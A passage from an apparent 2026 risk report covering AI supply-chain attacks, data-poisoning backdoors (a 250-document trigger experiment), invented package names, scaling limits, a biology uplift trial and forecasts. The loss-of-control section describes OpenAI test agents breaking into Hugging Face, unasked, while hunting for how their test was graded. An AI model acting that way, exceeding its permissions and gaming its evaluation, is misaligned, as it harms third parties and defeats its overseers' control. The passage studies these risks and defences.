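Another company, Hudson Rock, examined an archive of 433,909 files and matched 118,829 records from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. The "434,000 pipelines" were therefore almost certainly files, and one pipeline can produce many of them. SOCRadar's table lists 5,642 runs for the telecoms company Orange alone. It also lists Volkswagen with 2,242 runs but no secrets in the captured sample, so even a high-confidence match doesn't mean a usable password leaked.

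SOCRadar then checked the dates for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) already appeared in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM packages came out. Trivy is the likely source of those exposures. The first recorded exposure of the other 103 could have come from LiteLLM, though some of the 2,085 may have lost further credentials through it. The archive may also be incomplete, since 103 is a small number for a package with 119,000 downloads.

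The total could also be too low. GitGuardian notes that many of the stolen records contained working passwords but no company name, email address or server name, so nobody could match them to an organisation or warn their owners. The caveats disappeared as the figure spread. For example, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), describes the LiteLLM compromise as "impacting" all 2,500 organisations.

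Confirmed intrusions are much rarer. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* describes six prominent cases from the wider campaign. Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. It reportedly lost about four terabytes of data, including Social Security numbers from a database of more than 40,000 contractors. The European Union's cybersecurity service traced a breach at the European Commission to Trivy with high confidence. The stated losses for S&P Global and Guesty come from the extortionists, who have a reason to exaggerate. Hudson Rock inferred from the stolen files how the attackers got into each company.

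In October the attackers were testing stolen Amazon cloud logins within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models they could use at the victims' expense. This is evidence of attempted misuse, but it doesn't show how many accounts they got into. The lack of confirmed breaches five days after the release is weak reassurance, because companies can take months to discover an intrusion and many never announce one.

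### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is planting material in training data so that the model learns unwanted behaviour. The evidence for it is mostly experimental. Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published the best-known experiment in October 2025 (Souly, Rando et al., *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The researchers tried to give models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

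Researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. It was unreliable with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

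Surprisingly, 250 malicious documents were enough to attack both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text. If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. An attacker's task may therefore not get harder as training datasets grow.

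The experiment didn't show that 250 documents could do serious damage to a commercial model. The models were much smaller than the strongest commercial ones, and the attack made them produce gibberish, which is much less harmful than code with a hidden flaw. The researchers put the documents straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, which may well discard pages of random text. The main experiment also stopped before the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

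Earlier work suggests that some backdoors would survive that step. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned models of up to 7 billion parameters and then gave them this further training. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect when they poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, and an attack that made models produce gibberish survived at 0.001%. Even 0.001% is about six times the share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

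Another experiment tested whether an outsider could get material into a dataset. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever owns an address controls what future users download from it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that buying expired domains for $60 would have given them control of 0.01% of some popular datasets. They didn't poison anyone's model. Developers can detect swapped files by checking each one against a stored fingerprint.

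An attacker could also poison the smaller set of examples that a developer later uses to adjust an existing model. Adding clean data at that stage might not always weaken the poison, because the contrast between clean and poisoned examples might teach the model when to behave badly and when to behave normally. If so, a developer could test a suspicious dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the problem by mixing it with clean data.

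No one has publicly confirmed a case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed general-purpose model through its training data. The nearest famous example is the much cruder attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day of its launch in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. A successful backdoor would be far harder to notice, because the model would behave normally until someone used the trigger, and developers rarely publish their training data. Criminals may also have had little reason to try, since stolen passwords make money sooner and more predictably. The claim that attackers will poison commercial models is speculative, though tests have shown that the method works on smaller ones.

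### Invented package names

AI models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malware. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) measured how often models invent packages, using 16 models and 576,000 code samples. At least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models didn't exist. Many of the invented names came up again when the researchers repeated a prompt, so an attacker could find them by asking the same questions as other users.

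To test whether people would install packages whose names AI models had made up, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that models kept inventing. It had more than 30,000 downloads in about three months. Some of those would have come from automated systems that copy or scan everything on the package index, but the instructions for a project from the Chinese company Alibaba also included a step to install it.

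Neither study recorded a victim, and there is no well-documented theft that began with an invented package name. But criminals have long registered misspellings of real package names, and they could register invented ones in the same way. The error rates are for models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models that can search the package index before they answer probably make fewer of these errors. But agents now install packages themselves, which removes a programmer's chance to notice an unfamiliar name.

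### Which defences would have worked

How easily a risk can be addressed also matters when ranking risks, and this varies widely along the supply chain. Risks in libraries and build tools are the easiest to address. In each of the LiteLLM cases, an ordinary precaution at any of several points would have interrupted the sequence of events.

| Measure | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking exposed credentials at once | Probably, if Aqua had done it for Trivy | Yes, if LiteLLM had done it in May |
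| Fixing the version of build tools | Yes, because LiteLLM would not have fetched the malicious Trivy | No, because the attack did not come through a build tool |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Probably, because the stolen token would soon have expired | No, LiteLLM already used them |
| Signed releases | Only if users had checked how the release was published | No, because the signature was genuine |
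| Users fixing versions or delaying updates | Yes, for those users | Yes, for those users |

Revoking keys promptly is the only measure in the table that could have stopped both attacks at the source. It takes little work, but companies need to know which systems use a key to cancel it without breaking something. GitGuardian points to a related weakness in October, when an internal service held a token with an owner's full powers over LiteLLM's code. A token limited to one repository would have given the attacker much less access.

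Users can protect themselves by pinning versions, or naming the exact release to install instead of accepting the newest. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned versions, so the March attack did not affect it. In October the attackers published malicious container images too, and anyone who asked for the "latest" image received one. PyPI also recommends recording a fingerprint of each package so that the installer rejects altered files. It suggests waiting about three days before installing new releases, which would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks because PyPI removed the packages within hours. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless users make exceptions for them. And if everyone waited, fewer people would run new code early and notice problems, as McMahon did.

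A signature proves that a release came from the expected pipeline, but an attacker may have controlled that pipeline. According to its incident page, LiteLLM has since stopped storing a permanent signing key. This protects against theft of the key but wouldn't have helped in October, when the attacker got the pipeline to do the signing. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed the lookalike repository as the source of the code. An automatic check that compared that repository's name with the real one would have caught the substitution.

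Developers can release model files in formats that store only numbers and cannot run code, and users can compare a download's fingerprint with the one the developer published. Neither step reveals a backdoor that was already in the parameters. Invented package names are also fairly easy to guard against, because companies can restrict agents to an approved list of packages and package indexes can block names that models often invent. A short delay before installing helps less against these packages than it did with LiteLLM, because a malicious package with few users may go unnoticed for months.

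Data poisoning is the hardest of these attacks to prevent. Provenance records, which show where each document came from and when it was collected, would let a developer exclude untrusted sources or remove a bad one after discovering it. They are practical for the small, selected datasets used to adjust a model. They are less useful for the hundreds of billions of words used to train a large model, because a record shows which website a page came from but not whether its author was honest, and 250 poisoned documents are hard to find among hundreds of millions. Developers can also search the finished model for backdoors, but they don't know which trigger to look for.

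## What limits the growth of AI training

Each generation of large AI models has needed more text than the last, and far more computing power to process it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000 times in total. Growth at that pace has to end. For AI risk, the important questions are which resource will run short first and how much progress would slow when it does.

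### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

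For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards, so the compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra. Replacing D with C / 6N leaves a formula with one unknown, and the loss is lowest where αA / N^α equals βB / D^β. The two fitted exponents are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget:

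D / N = (B / A)^(1/α)

With α = 0.35 and B = 2.85 × A, this comes to 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an older model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. With these exponents, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 50 times the compute.

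A scaling law predicts a model's errors on text, not what the model can do. Researchers had to test Chinchilla to learn that it scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam, over 7 points better than earlier models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and inverse scaling, where bigger models do worse at a task. An ability can seem to emerge suddenly when a task requires many correct steps. If a job has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of jobs. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. The share of jobs finished can therefore seem to jump even when accuracy on each step improves smoothly, and the scaling law doesn't give the success rate per step.

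### When human-written text runs out

The stock of public text written by people is finite. Suppose that it comes to roughly 300 trillion tokens, and that a developer follows the 20-to-1 rule and uses all of it once. The size of the model and the compute are then:

N = (3 × 10^14) / 20 = 1.5 × 10^13 parameters

C = 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 operations

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024). Training text would run out at about 1,350 times that compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it would reach that level in autumn 2027, four and a half years after GPT-4's release. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that models would use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032.

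An error in the estimated stock of training text has little effect on the predicted date when the text runs out. More text also allows a larger model, so training compute rises with the square of the number of tokens. Twice as much text would run out when training runs use four times the compute, which at the present pace of growth is only ten months later.

The ratio of tokens to parameters matters much more. Developers now use far more tokens per parameter than the 2022 rule suggests, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run for millions of users. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 70B on over 10 times as many tokens as the rule suggests. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The table shows the point where 300 trillion tokens run out under three ratios.

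| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Compute when the text runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the 2022 rule) | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 200 (ten times the rule) | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| 1,900 (as for Llama 3 8B) | About 160 billion | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The last figure is only 14 times GPT-4's compute, a level that the fivefold trend reached around the end of 2024. Better data could raise this figure. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 result, other researchers agree that text and model size should grow together, but one group found that models trained on higher-quality data need fewer tokens per parameter.

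### Why the end of new text is not a wall

If new text ran out, progress would slow gradually, because developers could still enlarge their models. In the scaling law, one term of the avoidable error shrinks with more parameters and the other with more text. If their exponents are equal, the two terms are the same size at the best ratio of parameters to text. From that point, using ten times the compute only to add parameters would cut the avoidable error by about 28%, compared with 33% if the text grew too. Another tenfold increase would bring the total cut to 40%, compared with 55%. Without more text, the total cut could never exceed half. These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, so they illustrate the shape of the slowdown and not its exact size.

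Developers can also train on images, video and audio, which Epoch's 2024 study estimated could plausibly triple the available data. They can use models to generate training text too, but a model trained on its own output may learn the mistakes in it. Synthetic data therefore works best where a computer can check it, as with mathematical proofs and programs.

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. OpenAI used this method to build the first reasoning models, which it released in September 2024. Reasoning models also do more computing each time somebody uses them, so a developer can improve the answers without a bigger training run. According to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds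 or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. These methods avoid the shortage of text by using more chips and electricity, which are also limited.

### Power

In its yearly World Energy Outlook, published on 19 November 2026, the IEA projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The projection therefore implies growth of just under 16% a year, close to the 2025 rate.

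AI sites are growing much faster than data centres as a whole. The IEA tracks 93 of them with satellite images, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency estimates that their capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and will reach 50 when the sites are complete. All the world's data centres now have about 120 gigawatts, and the agency expects another 120 by 2030.

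Generating the electricity is often easier than delivering it. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, while the new transmission lines that serve it can take three to five times as long. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grids can now support, and the IEA does not expect all of it to go ahead. Some developers in the United States are building gas plants on site instead. But a plant without grid backup needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, and the wait for gas turbines is about five years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on the agency's findings.

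### Chips

Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy chips. Growth may have slowed further in the latest data, but Epoch AI says the change is not statistically significant and may be a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips appears in the sales figures. Shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

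Most of the advanced chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's most advanced production lines were still short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC said in January that it would spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. By July it needed 1.9 times as much new equipment as it had first estimated.

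### Packaging and memory

An AI chip must be packaged together with fast memory before it can be used. TSMC's process for this, called CoWoS, has been a bottleneck for years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives 130,000 and 200,000, citing a Taiwanese newspaper. By these estimates, capacity would grow by 54% to 114% in a year. Testing the finished packages also takes longer with each generation, and Nvidia's next chips could need up to seven times as long as those of two generations earlier.

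High-bandwidth memory is scarce too. The IEA said in 2026 that a shortage had developed over six months, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027. Memory matters most when people use a model, because the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again to produce each word. Epoch AI calculates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that this means reading 500 gigabytes per word for a model with a trillion parameters. The processors are often idle while they wait for this data. Epoch found that the memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year and their computing power by a factor of 3.4, so this bottleneck is easing.

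### Money

Spending figures for AI vary with what they include. The IEA put 2025 capital spending by the largest technology companies at over $400 billion and expected it to rise 75% in 2026. It put all data-centre investment in 2025 at $565 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion during 2026, nearly 1% of world output.

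The IEA expects about $4 trillion of further investment by 2030. Spread evenly over four or five years, that is $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, close to Epoch's estimate of the present rate. The two organisations count somewhat different things, but the comparison suggests that, if the IEA is right, spending is unlikely to keep growing by 70% a year.

Developers' income has grown fast enough to pay for much of this growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter. However, the IEA says that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay from their own balance sheets. Lenders and investors have to supply the rest, and they can change their minds in much less time than it takes to build a power line.

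### How the 2024 forecast has fared

Epoch's 2024 study examined whether developers could keep increasing training compute about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
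|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over many sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images, video and audio | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through a model's layers, which have to run one after another no matter how many chips are used. Epoch based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch expected more efficient chips, simpler arithmetic and longer training to cut power needs by a combined factor of 24, so a run 5,000 times larger would need only about 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts.

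So far the forecast looks sound, or slightly cautious. Epoch now estimates growth at fivefold a year, which would lead to a run of 2 × 10^29 operations in late 2028. The recent part of that trend is uncertain because Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. The study also expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the largest are already approaching one gigawatt. It assumed that one run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and had been quadrupling its total each year. At that rate, it would pass 100 million around the end of 2028.

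Epoch thought that power would limit growth first and chips second. By 2026 the IEA was listing packaging, memory and power equipment together as the bottlenecks, so the order is less clear than it seemed. Epoch's study also came out a month before the first reasoning models and gave little weight to a method that has since contributed a great deal.

### Has AI hit a wall?

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many commentators took these reports to mean that AI had hit a wall, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that "there is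 no wall".

Sutskever's claim was about one method, and later evidence partly supports it. On Epoch's index of general capabilities, models without reasoning have gained about 6 points a year, while the best models overall have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. AI has also improved at hacking and freelance work since his claim, so the wider claim that AI itself had stopped improving was wrong.

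Some of the disappointment with AI progress in 2024 was predictable from the scaling law, since ten times the compute has always reduced error only modestly. People who expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 mistook a normal improvement for a failure. They also had little reason then to expect reinforcement learning to work so well, and progress could now be surprisingly fast or slow too.

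Claims of a slowdown would be easier to judge if people agreed in advance on what counts as one. These thresholds are suggestions based on the current pace of each measure.

| Measure | Pace in late 2026 | What would count as a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's capabilities index | 14 points a year | Much less than 14 over a full year, for several developers |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times a year | A lower rate that lasts after Nvidia's new chips enter the figures |
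| Largest single data centre | Doubles every 7 months | No site near 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028 |
| Capital spending by the largest technology companies | About 75% a year | A year of flat or falling spending |

The size of the largest data centre may be the first measure to show a slowdown. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, the doubling time for the largest site's capacity will have lengthened to about 11 months. One disappointing model would not be enough to show a slowdown, nor would a test score that stops rising because models are already near the maximum. A gap between releases is also ambiguous, because a developer may hold back a finished model for safety reasons.

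### How soon the limits will bind

The case for an early slowdown is that training compute has been rising about fivefold a year, while the computing power of new chips has been rising about 2.5 times a year. Leading developers have managed this partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they cannot do indefinitely. Josh You of Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total, unless spending on AI more than doubled every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Josh You concludes that the growth of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

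Training time may become a limit sooner. Epoch AI calculates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to start again with newer methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five.

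Epoch AI's 2025 report *What will AI look like in 2030?* argues instead that scaling is likely to continue through 2030. Google DeepMind, which sells AI and so has an interest in that conclusion, commissioned the report, but its calculations are open to checking. Epoch's dashboard still describes the trends as set to continue until 2030. This conflicts with You's analysis less than it appears to, because the room for growth You describes could last for several more years.

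Shortages also prompt people to build more. TSMC is trying to expand its packaging capacity by half or more in a year, and the IEA thinks that investment in chips and energy equipment could push data-centre demand above its central projection after 2030. You does not expect a sudden stop either. Even if spending stayed flat, new chips would keep adding to total compute, each generation would do more per dollar, and researchers could train better models with the same compute. On this evidence, compute will most likely grow more slowly by around 2030. It is much harder to say how much that would slow gains in the models' abilities, since reasoning models sped up progress without changing the compute trend.

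### What the limits mean for risk

A limit on training would slow the arrival of new abilities more than the spread of existing ones. Open-weight models, which are only months behind in hacking, would keep catching up and might close the gap. Using a model of a given ability also gets cheaper every year. The IEA says that the energy needed for a typical AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If the cost of a hacking run fell that fast, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy would drop from $168 to about $17 within a year. Defenders would have more time to prepare for attacks that no model can yet carry out, but they would still have to deal with the attacks that are already possible.

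Epoch found that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, much faster than the capacity to supply it. Chip rental prices rose by about 30%. If this shortage continues, the strongest models will go to whoever can pay the most, and two companies could end up with most of the world's AI compute. That would make the industry easier to regulate, because there would be fewer places to inspect, but it would also give a few companies a great deal of power.

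The financial damage from an abrupt stop could be large. Epoch cites an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment contributed almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. If worldwide spending on AI halved from its 2026 rate, world output would fall by nearly half a percent, before counting losses to lenders or shareholders. AI-linked shares fell in October 2026 over doubts about returns, and a fund that holds companies renting out AI infrastructure had lost over 43% for the year by mid-November. These figures measure how exposed the economy is to a crash, but the crash is speculative, and nobody has a good estimate of its probability.

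Growth in AI training could stop while chips and power are still plentiful if investors lose confidence. Training could also level off without a crash, because the same data centres can earn money by running existing models. That would depend on customers continuing to pay, and the tenfold growth in demand is estimated from rough proxies, at prices that may not cover the full cost of the buildings and chips.

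## Risks that cannot yet be measured well

People warn that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, that AI systems will escape human control, or that machines will soon outperform every human expert. These claims are graver than a crash in AI spending, and they also lack reliable probability estimates. No measurement settles them, but a useful speculative claim includes a causal path from present systems to the harm, early signs that people could observe, a date or threshold, and a result that would refute it.

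Early signs let people check a claim before the harm arrives, and a date or threshold stops its supporters from postponing the harm each time it fails to appear. Evidence can't support a claim that no result could refute, because every observation fits it equally well. Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents had a date, so anyone can check it in September 2027. But, as Martin complained, it had no causal path, so nobody knows which early signs to look for before then.

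### Biological weapons

A biological attack would take many steps, and researchers can safely study only a few of them. The 2024 studies that found AI gave no advantage over the internet looked at gathering information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the practical work.

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts on five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally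 block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

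The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require more than 600 participants, about four times as many as they had.

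In the same trial, 69% of participants with AI managed to grow cells, against 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the trial's main result. Together, these results suggest that the models helped beginners a little and very probably did not triple their success.

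Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Hardly any did, so the forecast for the AI group was far too high. The forecasts also implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

The trial is a poor guide to how much the models of late 2026 would help beginners. GPT-5 was available only for its last two weeks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released several generations of models. The models in the trial often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, mistakes that better models may stop making. The beginners also struggled with the physical skills. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Newer models should help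 much more if lack of knowledge held the beginners back, but they may not if the problem was lack of practice.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. Their trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. It also tested only beginners, whereas trained scientists might get more from AI because they can spot its mistakes. One of the trial's two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which would have reason to welcome a reassuring result. But the researchers registered their main measure before they began and kept the analysts from knowing who was in which group, which leaves little room for a funder's preferences to influence the result.

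Risk models for biological attacks have few measurements like these, so repeating the trial would be worth the cost. If 600 beginners using current models did no better than 600 using the internet, the claim that AI gives novices dangerous laboratory skills would lose much of its support. If the beginners using AI did much better, the trial would provide measured evidence for that claim.

### Loss of control

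People lose control of an AI system when it acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and they fail to stop it. This happened on a small scale in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had not told them to attack the company. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). According to AI as Normal Technology, hundreds of agents took part and were trying to find out how the test was graded. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

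*OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test and that an internal research model drove most of the activity. The incident shows that agents can break into another company's systems without anyone asking them to, but not how often OpenAI's public models would do this.

Safety researchers mostly read the incident as a warning about agents' goals. Training had rewarded the agents for high scores, and they pursued them in a way their developers would never have approved. Under this interpretation, the problem will get worse as agents become more capable and learn to conceal their reasoning.

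Security practitioners mostly blame OpenAI for running dangerous software without containing it properly, and don't see the incident as a new milestone in hacking. There is also good evidence for this view. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had dealt with an earlier incident on 4 July, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training. Two days later the agents were again doing things they should not have been able to do. OpenAI did not connect its own test with the break-in until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. Some in the security industry were more alarmed. Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026) called the incident a warning shot.

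These readings are partly compatible, since the agents' goals explain why they tried to get in and the missing precautions explain why they succeeded. The remaining disagreement is about future incidents. If better containment is enough, incidents should become rarer at companies that adopt it, even as their models improve. If the safety researchers are right, agents will keep finding ways around precautions that worked on earlier agents, and will get better at hiding it. Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote AI as Normal Technology, take a position in between. They consider the break-in preventable but think developers will have to invest much more in control for it to keep working.

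Anyone who treats the break-in as evidence for a larger danger has to accept that a quiet period would be evidence against it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the claim that agents will regularly cause serious damage against their developers' wishes. Suppose also that they see a 25% chance of another such break-in within a year, and that one would raise their estimate to 40%. Then a year without one has to lower it:

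(0.20 − 0.25 × 0.40) / 0.75 ≈ 0.13

The drop from 20% to 13% is modest, and it depends on the assumption that people would notice a break-in. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' work, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Outside checks would make a year without reported break-ins more informative. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess the models' behaviour, according to OpenAI's statement on the incident (2026).

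### Forecasts of superhuman AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

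Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029. He said this to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give no date. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change.

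The last column of the table contains suggestions, not tests that the forecasters have all agreed to.

| Forecast | What it rests on | What would count against it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researchers probably arrive in 2027 | An estimate that AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times | Leading companies still depend on human researchers, although nobody slowed development |
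| Erdil: full automation around 2040 | Doubt that AI can keep accelerating its own development with fixed computing power | AI research speeds up several times over without a matching rise in computing power |
| Kapoor and colleagues: quick gains in ability, slower effects on society | The gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones, and the slowness of institutions | Experts routinely accept AI agents' open-ended research, and whole industries reorganise within months |

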